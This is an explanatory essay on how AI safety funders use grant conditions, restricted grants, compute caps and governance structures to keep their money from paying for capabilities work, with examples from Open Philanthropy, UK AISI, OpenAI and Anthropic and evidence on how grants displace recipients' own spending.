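# Grant conditions and governance mechanisms for keeping AI safety funds out of capabilities work

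## How money given for safety ends up paying for capabilities

Grant conditions and governance mechanisms are legal tools that AI safety donors use to try to control how their money is used. A grant condition is a term in the agreement between donor and recipient, such as a requirement to spend the money only on a named project. A governance mechanism applies to the recipient's own structure, such as who chooses the directors, what investors may earn, and what the founding documents allow. Donors have a particular reason to want both, because some of the organisations they funded to make AI less dangerous have also made it more powerful. One of them, OpenAI, is now one of the world's leading AI developers.

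### Safety work and capabilities work

Capabilities work is research, engineering or spending whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful, such as training a new model with ten times the computing power of the last one. Safety work mainly makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, for example by testing how often a finished model can be tricked into helping with a cyberattack. A large part of safety work is alignment, the study of how to build systems that follow human intent and stay under human control. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI researchers have to show what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show what nobody can make it do. Some funders pay for alignment research directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs a grant programme for alignment alone. Its *Funding 60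 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the programme's total funding at £27 million.

Much research advances both safety and capabilities, and is usually called dual-use. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI worked on the method from 2017 as a first step towards systems that do what people want. It also helped turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT, which millions of people wanted to use. Its defenders argue that someone had to build this simple solution before anyone could study the harder problems of alignment, and that developers would soon have found it anyway. Critics reply that it removed an obstacle to selling language models and so drew large sums into capabilities work.

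The overlap also affects how researchers measure safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave each of some two dozen chat models a single capability score, computed from a dozen standard tests, and checked how closely it tracked the models' results on safety tests. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used as a measure of alignment with human preferences. That was higher than the average correlation among the capability tests themselves, which was 67.5%. A developer could therefore raise its "alignment" result just by training a bigger model. Other safety tests did not track capability, but Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which ones would. The exact figures are old, since the models date from 2024, but for a donor the word "safety" in a proposal is still weak evidence of what the work will do.

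### Four routes from safety money to capabilities

The recipient may spend the gift directly on capabilities work. The terms of a general-support grant allow this, since the recipient can use the money for anything within its mission. Open Philanthropy (2017), now called Coefficient Giving and the largest funder of AI safety, recommended $30 million in general support for OpenAI while noting that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art.

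Displacement is harder to see because the recipient can spend the grant exactly as promised. Suppose a company already pays for a safety team. A donor offers to cover the team's costs, and the company accepts and moves its own money to a larger training run. The grant pays for safety work, but the company's capabilities budget grows. Economists have looked for this effect in foreign aid for health. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, discuss a 2010 analysis which estimated that governments cut their own health spending by at least 43 cents for every extra dollar of aid. Researchers have disputed that analysis's data and methods. The more recent *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* also links aid that passes through government budgets to lower health spending by the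 governments themselves. The 43-cent estimate should not be applied to AI companies, but they have much the same incentive to spend their own money elsewhere when a donor covers something they would have bought anyway.

A donor can also get exactly the work it paid for and still build up an organisation that later does something else. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with no products or revenue. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that donors gave $137 million in cash, along with computing credits, and that the lab created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money from investors, built its first product in 2020 and launched ChatGPT in 2022. The early donations were far too small to pay for later models, but they paid for the staff, research and reputation that attracted investors. OpenAI does not accept that it changed course,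 and wrote that its "words and approach changed to serve the same goal". A donor who wanted a research lab without commercial motives may disagree.

People and ideas also move between safety and capabilities work. In 2017 Dario Amodei was a researcher at OpenAI and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy; he later co-founded Anthropic, another frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models). Published findings spread even more easily than staff. Many donors fund interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, as safety work. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay by a Stanford researcher, credits sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word in a text to the others, with numerous fundamental improvements to models. The essay uses this to defend interpretability against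 sceptics who doubt that it is useful, but a donor worried about capabilities would see it as a drawback. However, the essay uses the term "interpretability" broadly, and much of the analysis it refers to was informal experiment of a kind that safety donors rarely fund.

Some funders do not treat support for a frontier lab as leakage. Open Philanthropy argued in 2017 that close involvement with a leading developer was among its best ways to increase safety research, since such companies employ the top researchers and can make the subject respectable. It also thought that OpenAI would matter far more than organisations working only on risk if very powerful AI came soon. Others add that the most dangerous behaviour appears first in the most capable models, so researchers without access to those models study the wrong systems. On this view, some help to capabilities is justified, particularly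 if the company could have raised the money elsewhere.

The argument is reasonable, but a donor who accepts it gives up on controlling how the recipient spends the money and relies entirely on influencing the people who run the company. If that influence fails, the donor has paid for capabilities work and received nothing in exchange.

### Donors, investors and the organisations they pay

A donor owns nothing after giving money away. Its power is greatest before the payment, when it can attach terms to the gift or refuse to make it. Later it can enforce the agreement and decline to renew. An investor buys a claim on profits, usually with votes and sometimes with a seat on the board. Those rights last as long as the investor holds the shares, which it can also sell.

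The distinction between donors and investors is less clear in practice. A donor can negotiate for a board seat, as Open Philanthropy did at OpenAI, and an investor can agree to hold shares without votes. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the seven technology companies that bought Anthropic stock in a private sale in November 2026 took shares that carry no vote on general matters. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose fortunes fund much of AI safety philanthropy, also invested in Anthropic's first funding round.

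What a donor or investor can ask for depends on the legal form of the recipient:

- A nonprofit may earn money but has no owners to pay it to, and must use it for its stated purpose.
- A private foundation is a nonprofit that usually gets its money from one family or company and spends it mainly on grants to others. Good Ventures, which Moskovitz and Cari Tuna started in 2011, is one.
- A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose stated in its charter.
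- A trust is an arrangement under which trustees hold property or powers for a purpose, or for the benefit of other people, and may not use them for themselves.

Frontier labs combine these forms. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that sells ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes that company as a public benefit corporation (PBC) with the same mission as the foundation. Anthropic is also a PBC, and a trust elects a majority of its directors. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company.

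### Why commercial pressure is so strong

Training a frontier model takes more chips, data centres and electricity than any donor can pay for. OpenAI estimated in 2019 that it would have to raise about $10 billion to reach its goal, more than seventy times the cash its donors had given. By the end of 2024 it had concluded that it would need far more.

Philanthropy has grown quickly since then. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety, security and training new people rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it expects a total of more than $1 billion in 2026. Rough estimates for 2026 in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the main funders, add up to about $1.8 billion, with some double counting. About a seventh of that comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a stake in OpenAI.

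The companies have grown much faster. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its first public share offering had raised about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to shareholders who sold. The private sale to technology companies raised another $26 billion. From the two sales, Anthropic took in, before fees, roughly 65 times what all the funders in the digest expected to give in the whole year. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

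Much of the money is already committed. From the prospectus, Zinner counts about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due within twelve months, and roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Coefficient Giving's largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, would cover less than one day of the first year's payments.

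A company with such bills has to maintain its access to capital, which gives investors bargaining power. Their preference for companies with familiar terms can influence a company even if they never ask it to drop a safety project. OpenAI gave this preference as its reason for wanting to replace its 2019 structure, which capped investors' profits. It said that at the scale of funding it now needed, investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". A donor who supplies one or two per cent of a company's budget cannot make a comparable threat.

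Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, believes that this pressure overrides legal form altogether. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three "move to the beat of the market" whenever mission and money conflict. Anthropic's offering is some evidence that investors do not always get the terms they want. The shares sold above the expected price range although public buyers received very little control over the board. A company can keep unusual rules while demand for its shares is strong. But Anthropic has not yet struggled to raise money for a year as a public company, so it is unclear whether its rules would survive that.

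### What to ask about each tool

Under this kind of pressure, the wording of a safeguard tells a funder rather little about its strength. Three questions tell more.

A governance tool may not stay in force. OpenAI's cap on investors' profits was a central promise of its 2019 structure, and it lasted six years. A funder relying on the cap would have needed to notice when the company began planning to remove it, and to have a way to object.

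If a grant recipient's board can block a product but never has, managers may be avoiding proposals they expect the board to reject, or the board may be unwilling to use its power. Outsiders can't tell which until safety and revenue conflict. Using the power once at real cost to the company is therefore better evidence that the board works than many years without using it.

Governance mechanisms differ in who can change them. Neither side can ordinarily rewrite a signed grant agreement alone. Directors and shareholders acting together can usually amend a company's charter, so the people it restrains may also be the people who can loosen it. With a trust, a funder has to find out who appoints the trustees and whether the company or its shareholders can take away the trustees' powers without their consent.

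## Defining the work the money may not pay for

A grant agreement can keep money out of capabilities work only if both sides can identify that work. This is hard even when everyone acts in good faith, as with a Stanford project that UK AISI funds through its alignment programme. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers make it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. The new one follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to steer training towards aligned models. The team will also test whether a change to the model's attention mechanism makes training converge faster and improves performance, and a frontier lab would want such gains regardless of their effect on safety.

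A funder can draw the line by topic, by activity, by effect or by its own judgement of each case.

### Permitted topics

Most funders list the topics they will pay for. Open Philanthropy named 21 areas in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research, worth about $40 million, and said it expected to support some work outside them. The research agenda in Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) is also open to questions it does not list. The AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million from AI companies and philanthropies, asked in its *RFP* (2024) for research on verifying and evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

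A list of excluded work takes almost no effort to check, and it lets a funder reject a proposal for a faster chip or a better coding assistant without arguing about motives. But it does not catch capabilities work that applicants present under a permitted heading. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers may describe work that mainly advances capabilities as safety work to appeal to grantmakers.

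Some permitted topics include capability gains by design. In *TAIS RFP* (2025), its detailed guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy asked for ways to train small models that are weak when they answer at once but much stronger when they reason at length in plain language. The safety benefit is that people can read and monitor written reasoning, but a small model that reasons well is also a good product. Open Philanthropy required proposals to push "further toward externalized reasoning than commercial researchers are already incentivized to do". That condition screens out work companies would have paid for anyway, but it does not stop them from using the results.

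The guide also welcomes interpretability work that brings out a model's full abilities during testing, and calls strong versions of this a form of "capability augmentation". The AI Safety Fund's topics include using AI systems to oversee other AI systems. The suggested reading for that topic includes a paper on AutoGen, a framework for building applications from several cooperating models.

Neither Open Philanthropy's guide nor the AI Safety Fund's call contains a general rule against capabilities work. The AI Safety Fund does require applicants to address the "potential downstream implications of the findings", which an evaluator could read as covering capabilities. It also prefers open-source release, which would make any useful by-product available to every frontier lab. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* does not address capabilities either. UK AISI's *The Alignment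 Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives four examples of costs the programme will not cover: lobbying, equipment meant mainly to outlast the project, staff training and spending unrelated to the project's aims.

### Banned activities

Some calls exclude building or improving models, though apparently for other reasons. The organisers of a British call on systemic AI safety wanted research on society rather than on models. According to *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), the call ruled out fine-tuning that makes a model's answers more factual but accepted work on how users come to trust legitimate content. In June 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for work on global health and wellbeing as AI advances. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), that call was not for developing new AI tools, models or applications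 for specific health outcomes.

Exclusions like these are easy to apply when the funder wants no model-building at all. A technical safety funder can rarely rule it out, because its grantees have to train and modify models to study them. A broad ban might also conflict with the funder's other programmes. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026, offered money for using AI to improve human decisions.

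A narrower rule is to ban training runs above a set amount of computation. Ren and colleagues use a standard approximation for that amount:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 2 trillion tokens (the word fragments it learns from) takes about 10²³ operations. An auditor with no research background can check that figure against cloud bills and training logs. A fairly low cap on operations would still leave room for a good deal of safety research. For work on more transparent model designs, for example, Open Philanthropy asked applicants to eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, which is tiny by current standards.

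The cap does not restrict improvements that need little computation. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one two-thousandth of the run above, and developers use fine-tuning to turn a raw model into a product. The cap also allows a grantee to test an idea on small models that a company then applies to large ones, as could happen with the Stanford optimiser. A fixed cap becomes looser over time, because better methods get more capability out of the same computation.

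### Testing for effects

A funder can instead ask how the finished work changes a model. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) used the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that arise as a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. Suppose two teams each raise a model's score on a safety test by four points, but the first leaves its general ability unchanged while the second raises the score by making the model better at almost everything. Only the first team has clearly reduced risk, since a more able model can also do more harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure a method's effect on both its safety goal and general ability, such as accuracy on a standard image-recognition test.

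The two measurements have different units, so a rule against raising capabilities "more than safety" means little until the funder chooses a baseline. One option is the trend across existing models. If each extra point of general ability has usually come with half a point of safety, a method that adds two points of ability should add one point of safety by default. A method that adds two points of ability and four of safety exceeds the trend by three points of safety. It would satisfy a clause that asks for a better balance between safety and capabilities, but not one that allows no externalities, because the model is still two points more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended improving the balance, and suggested the stricter rule for researchers who want to be more cautious.

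Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that plenty of neglected problems don't require them, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build the systems and then study them. The reply is more convincing now that outsiders can pay to use frontier models, an expense Open Philanthropy offered grants to cover in 2025.

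Ren and colleagues applied the same idea to safety tests. They gave each model a capability score based on its results on general tests of subjects such as logic, mathematics and medicine. The score was the weighted combination of those results that differed most between models, which they found using a statistical method called principal component analysis. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

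| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly (used in research on overseeing advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resists machine-written prompts designed to break its rules | −42.8% |
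| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests in the study tracked capability closely. A negative figure means that more capable models were less safe on that measure. Larger models knew more about ethics, for example, but were also more inclined to agree with the user. Reducing sycophancy therefore goes against the trend, so it is a better sign of safety work than progress on TruthfulQA. The biosecurity figure is almost bound to be negative, because models score better on that test by knowing less.

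Whether a safety property appears to track capability can depend on how it is measured. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy when they measured calibration error directly, and 95.5% when they used the Brier score, a common alternative. The Brier score also includes a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so it partly measures ability. The grant agreement should name the measure in advance, because a grantee who can choose it after seeing the results could report whichever looks better.

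These correlations describe tests rather than individual projects. A team could improve a model's result on a capability-heavy test without making the model more capable, and the study's figures would not show this. Testing the same model before and after the change would show it. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to this practice voluntarily, because similar norms have faded once a test became popular. A funder has more leverage than a research community because it can write the comparison into the contract.

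The study also left out transparency research and trojans (hidden behaviours trained into a model), both of which Open Philanthropy's 2025 call covers. Ren and colleagues advised reassessing safety tests regularly as training methods change. Open Philanthropy used similar reasoning in 2025 without any statistics. For its work on jailbreaks, it wanted cases in which a model competently pursues a forbidden goal, not cases in which the model misunderstands or makes a mistake, because it expected mistakes to become rarer as developers made models more capable. A programme officer can apply that rule to a proposal before any experiment exists, but the rule depends on that forecast being right.

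Running a dozen standard tests twice is cheap. Testing the Stanford optimiser properly would cost much more, because it would require training matching models at several sizes with both the old and new methods. In either case, the results come after the recipient has spent much of the money. Mathematical theory may offer nothing to test, and measurements on one model can't show what other people will do with an idea after it is published.

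### The funder's judgement

UK AISI relies heavily on judgement. Its *Our priority research areas* sets the scope with two broad questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Applicants who are unsure whether they qualify should apply, and UK AISI then decides. In the first round, it received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Shortlisted applicants worked with an expert for several weeks before a separate panel assessed their full proposals.

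Such close attention can catch problems that a list would miss. A reviewer could ask the Stanford team why it needs the test of faster convergence, or ask it to discuss the result with the funder before publishing. But experts are expensive, and a funder does not have them in every subject. Open Philanthropy warned applicants in several areas, including new model designs, that it "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". Reputation can also mislead reviewers. Ren and colleagues use the term "safety by association" for people's habit of accepting work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it.

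It also matters who judges, because a frontier lab is badly placed to decide whether a by-product valuable to frontier labs should count against a project. OpenAI put £5.6 million into UK AISI's alignment programme, Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners, and each funder in the coalition may score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all paid into the AI Safety Fund, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Those four companies founded the Forum, an industry body that now manages the fund. The fund describes itself as independent of its funders and accepts applicants who criticise them. These ties do not show that the companies steer grants towards work they can use.

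A funder's judgement is also hard to write into a contract. A recipient that promises to avoid whatever the funder later regards as capabilities work cannot plan research or hire staff with confidence. And the reasoning behind past decisions can be lost when a programme ends. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* is closed to applications, and the institute does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026. The project's application guidance contains no rule on capabilities that a successor could adopt.

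### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is hard to classify under all of these definitions. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. Researchers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the original model until it produces answers the second model rates highly. The procedure rewards whatever people prefer, which may be honesty, politeness or competence.

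Those who consider training models on human feedback to be safety work argue first that people have difficulty writing down everything they want. A system that pursues an incomplete list of goals may sacrifice whatever the list leaves out, and comparisons let people express wishes that they cannot specify. Defenders also distinguish what a model can do from how readily people can direct it, and say that human feedback makes models easier to direct. The method also gave safety researchers new problems to study. In 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for research on models that learn to exploit their human raters' mistakes, which researchers can study in real assistants only because developers train them this way.

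Hendrycks and Mazeika, by contrast, argue that users prefer smarter models, so training on preferences about summaries or code pushes a model towards general ability. They would rather have researchers model lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. Ren and colleagues describe critics who call the usual approach "business alignment" because it fits models to the tasks customers pay for.

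The measurements do not settle the dispute. Ren and colleagues found that some of the best base models, which have not had chat training, beat many chat models on MT-Bench, the conversation test. This is a good reason to doubt MT-Bench as a measure of safety, but it is not evidence that feedback makes a model more capable. It may even suggest that the model's underlying ability matters more. Chat models were also less well calibrated than base models, with an average increase in error of 11.5%.

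Human feedback may have improved models mostly by making them more useful, a gain that a definition of capabilities work based only on test scores would miss. Adding commercial value to the definition would solve that problem but create a worse one. Customers also pay for models that are reliable, honest and hard to misuse, so the ban would cover much of the work that safety donors want.

Few of these rules would have stopped a grant for the method in 2017. The work was on topic, the early experiments were small, and there were no chatbots on which to measure its effect. A perceptive reviewer might have foreseen the commercial use, but would have had to guess how soon companies would develop the method without the grant. A donor unwilling to take that risk could have paid only for research on the method's failures. That policy is defensible, but it relies on other people to develop the method.

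### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration and combines all four approaches. The numbers in it are examples.

> The Recipient shall spend the grant only on the Project described in Schedule 1. The Recipient shall not use the grant to train any model with more than 10²³ operations, or to develop a method whose main expected effect is to make AI models generally more capable or cheaper to train. The Recipient shall run the tests in Schedule 2 on the same model before and after applying each method that the grant pays for. If the average score rises by more than two points, the Recipient shall not share the method outside the Project until the Funder has replied in writing, which the Funder shall do within 30 days.

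The clause would delay some useful safety work. Suppose an interpretability team finds that parts of a model are just noise and that removing them improves its performance, a possibility Open Philanthropy raises in its guide. Evaluators would need the method quickly, because a test for dangerous abilities is misleading if it understates what the model can do. But if the method raises the model's average score by three points, the team would have to wait for permission, and the developer might release the model in the meantime.

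The clause would also let a grantee publish a new benchmark that helps capabilities researchers, without asking for approval. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations asked for difficult tests of what AI agents can do, so that developers and governments can recognise dangerous abilities. A grantee building such a test doesn't train a model or develop a method for improving one, so there is nothing to compare before and after. But developers also use benchmarks as goals. Open Philanthropy observed in its 2025 guide that capability benchmarks had helped by "establishing clear targets for future capabilities efforts".

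## Restricting a grant to safety work

Once the funder and the recipient agree on which work the money is for, they can write that purpose into the contract as a restricted grant. The recipient may then spend the money only on that purpose, and the funder needs a way to check how it is spent.

Funders differ greatly in how closely they check grants. The Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit, gives away about $5 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to somewhat over $300,000. Its *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) sets fairly light conditions. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI, is much stricter. Its *Grant Funding Agreement*, the standard contract for the alignment projects it funds, is about thirty pages long. Other funders in the same programme may use different terms.

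### From the purpose clause to the audit

A DSIT recipient must use the grant "solely for the delivery of the Funded Activities", which an annex describes, and may not change those activities unilaterally. A team whose first experiment fails therefore needs agreement before it tries something else. The clause keeps the grant out of capabilities work only if the annex describes the activities narrowly enough. One of Foresight's four funding areas is tools that automate scientific research, and a grantee could build a very capable AI research assistant in that area without breaking any term.

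Both funders require an itemised budget, which turns the grant's purpose into a list of costs. UK AISI accepts wages only for people who work directly on the project and whose hours have a full audit trail, according to *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*. It accepts equipment if the project uses it more than half the time, and deducts its remaining value at the end. A company could use a funded server for its own work the rest of the time, but would need DSIT's written consent to sell the server or change its use.

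Overheads, which are shared costs such as rent and administration, are the easiest part of a grant to spend on something else because nobody can trace a share of the electricity bill to one project. Foresight limits them to 10% of direct research costs. UK AISI lets applicants claim 20% of labour costs without further paperwork, or submit their own calculation for review. For a project with direct costs of 100,000, of which 70,000 is wages, Foresight would pay at most 10,000 for overheads and UK AISI would pay 14,000 at the 20% rate. If the organisation's real overheads are 25,000, it has to find the rest elsewhere.

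Foresight usually pays the whole grant at once, which leaves it little hold over the grantee except the prospect of another grant. For larger projects that last several years, it may pay in instalments as the grantee meets milestones. DSIT pays monthly, and only for work that the recipient has already done and paid for. The recipient submits its claim by the tenth working day of the following month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving it. An organisation can therefore be out of pocket for more than two months, which would matter little to a frontier lab but may be more than a small safety nonprofit can afford. UK AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

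DSIT also requires the recipient to keep the grant separate in its books. Within six months of the end of its financial year, the recipient must send either audited accounts that show the grant separately from other funds, or an auditor's certificate with its ordinary audited accounts. It may charge the auditor's fee to the grant. DSIT and the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, can carry out their own checks for up to seven years after the agreement ends.

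DSIT asks for progress reports every month, and Foresight asks for them twice a year. Foresight's reports must cover how the grantee used the money and how its progress compares with the agreed milestones. Foresight's published terms do not mention separate accounts or an audit, which is sensible for its smallest grants because an audit could cost a large part of a $10,000 grant.

### Why many funders prefer general support

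General support needs little of this paperwork, and the recipient can change direction when the research does. If a developer replaces a model while a group is studying its weaknesses, a group with general support can switch to the new model. General support also pays for things that project budgets leave out. UK AISI will not cover contingency costs or the work of seeking more funding, so an organisation funded only by such grants would have no money to cover gaps between them.

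Restricting a grant creates more work for both sides. A six-month DSIT project can involve six claims and six progress reports, as well as the audit, and someone at the funder has to read them all. If the recipient knows better than the funder which safety project to do next, the restriction also leads to a worse choice of projects.

That last argument depends on trust, and funders who give general support often vet recipients more thoroughly at the start. In its call for proposals on AI governance, Open Philanthropy set a higher standard for general support than for project grants because general support is harder to assess. It expected an organisation's plans to stay close to work it had already done well, and advised organisations with very different plans to apply for a project grant. First-time recipients typically got $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and the grant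 could be renewed, possibly for more money, if the project succeeded.

Open Philanthropy's support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of AI safety, shows how gradual this can be. In 2016 it recommended $500,000 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. It later recommended $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget, largely because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed some of the work very favourably. It was still sceptical of the research as a whole, but the money was unlikely to end up in capabilities work because MIRI had no product to build. A frontier lab could spend unrestricted money in many ways that a safety donor would object to, so restricting the grant looks like the obvious solution there.

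### How a lab can keep its promise and still spend more on capabilities

Suppose a lab plans to spend $100 million of its own money this year, $20 million of it on safety and $80 million on capabilities. A donor gives it another $10 million, restricted to safety. The lab can respond in several ways (figures in millions of dollars):

| What the lab does | Its own safety spending | Grant | Total safety | Capabilities |
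|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives no grant | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Keeps its plan | 20 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Cuts its own safety budget by 4 | 16 | 10 | 26 | 84 |
| Cuts its own safety budget by 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 90 |

In the last row, the donor has in effect paid for $10 million of capabilities work. But the lab spent every restricted dollar on safety and can prove it with timesheets and invoices. An auditor tracing the grant would find nothing wrong, because the lab redirected only its own money.

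Let *G* be the grant and *d* the displaced share, meaning the part of the grant that the lab offsets by cutting its own safety spending. If the lab moves everything it saves to capabilities, then:

safety gains (1 − *d*) × *G*

capabilities gain *d* × *G*

This can happen without the lab intending it. If its managers treat the grant as extra income and keep dividing the total 20 to 80, they will spend $22 million on safety and $88 million on capabilities, so *d* is 0.8. An unrestricted gift of $10 million would have had the same result. The restriction only forces a change if the grant is larger than the amount the lab would have chosen to spend on safety without it.

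The displaced amount *dG* can be at most *S*, the amount the lab had planned to spend on safety itself. The lab in the example could displace all of a $10 million grant but at most $20 million of a $50 million grant, so the larger grant would raise total safety spending by at least $30 million. The danger is therefore greatest when a donor makes a small grant to a rich lab for something the lab already does. If the lab spends none of its own money on the funded work, the grant cannot displace any spending on it.

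A group that does only safety work may also shift its own money when a grant arrives, but it will spend that money on other safety work or save it. Other donors may then give the group less, and they can use the difference however they choose.

How much displacement a donor should tolerate depends on how harmful it thinks capabilities work is. Suppose it believes that a dollar of capabilities work does *k* times as much harm as a dollar of safety work does good. The grant is then worthwhile only if 1 − *d* > *kd*, which means *d* < 1/(1 + *k*). A donor that considers the harm and the good equal can accept any displacement below one half. If it thinks the harm is three times as large, the limit is one quarter.

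### How much recipients have displaced

The closest evidence comes from government grants for company research. Bajgar and Srholec (2023), in *Are Subsidies to Business R&D Effective?*, studied a Czech programme that paid out about €340 million between 2011 and 2018. Independent evaluators scored each proposal, and projects above a threshold received money. Companies just above and just below the threshold should be similar apart from the grant, so a difference in their later spending is probably due to it.

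The results depended on company size. *Crowding in or crowding out?* (2025), the published version of the study, reports that in companies with fewer than 250 employees, each unit of subsidy was associated with about 2.3 units of additional research spending. These companies added their own money, so *d* was below zero. In larger companies, public money replaced private money while the project lasted, and total research spending did not clearly rise. Bajgar and Srholec attribute much of the difference to access to finance, since a small company may be unable to pay for a good project without help. A large company also has many projects under way and can apply for a grant for one it would have carried out anyway.

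Other research on company grants is more reassuring. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* combines 52 studies and finds that, on average, public money doesn't displace private money, but doesn't substantially add to it either. *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies* estimates that each public dollar adds an average of 7.5 cents of private spending. But an average can hide opposite effects in small and large companies. Bajgar and Srholec also distrust the method behind most earlier work, which compares companies that received grants with others that merely look similar in the data.

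What Works Growth's *Evidence Review* (2015) points out that public support makes up little of a large company's research budget, so any benefit is harder to detect. That could explain why total spending did not seem to rise in the large Czech companies, but not why the privately funded part fell. Size also mattered in Spain, where Sancho-Bosch and Huergo's *When More Is Not Better* (2025) found that the larger the company, the smaller the share of its research the state could pay for before the benefit began to decline.

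Estimates for governments vary more. The 43-cent figure for health aid is at the high end of the estimates Batniji and Bendavid discuss. Another study of low-income countries linked each dollar of health aid to a 14-cent cut in the government's own health spending. When American governments gave money to lower levels of government, the recipients displaced between 10 and 75 cents of each dollar, whatever the money was for. In Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand, governments appear to have raised their own HIV spending when donors spent more.

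Comparisons like these can mislead, because donors often choose places where the government already spends little. AidData's *How does foreign aid change public spending in a country* reports an experiment in Malawi that avoided this problem. Researchers asked 460 members of parliament and local councillors to divide real school supplies among schools in their areas, and told a random selection of them which schools already had foreign aid. Politicians who learned that a school had aid were 22–29% less likely to give that school anything. This measures how often politicians withheld supplies rather than how much money they moved, so it is not an estimate of *d*. But it shows that learning of a grant can by itself change what other people spend.

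How the money is delivered may also matter. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (Van de Sijpe, 2013) separated aid that passes through a government's budget from aid that does not, using technical cooperation as a proxy for the second kind. In health and education, technical cooperation displaced at most a small amount of the government's own spending. A donor to AI safety could imitate this by hiring outside researchers to examine a lab's models instead of paying the lab to do it. The lab might still cut its own testing team in response, but its managers would have no new money to allocate.

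None of these studies covers an AI company. A frontier lab resembles the large Czech companies in that it can pay for a $10 million project itself. But the Czech companies were applying for money to do research they expected to profit from. If a lab had no plans to do some kinds of safety research, as may be the case, a grant for that work would displace little of the lab's own spending.

Displaced money is also more harmful in a lab than in a government. In Malawi, the politicians still gave the supplies to schools, and most explained their choices in terms of fairness and need. They were no more likely to favour their supporters or their relatives' schools when they knew about the aid. A lab that moves money out of its safety budget will probably spend it on capabilities work, which the donor wanted to avoid funding, so a rate of displacement that a health donor could accept may be too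 high for a safety donor.

### Fixing the recipient's own spending

The usual remedy is a clause requiring the recipient to keep its own spending on the funded purpose at or above a baseline. Public funders in the United States call this "maintenance of effort". In the example, the lab would have to spend at least $20 million of its own money on safety to qualify for the $10 million.

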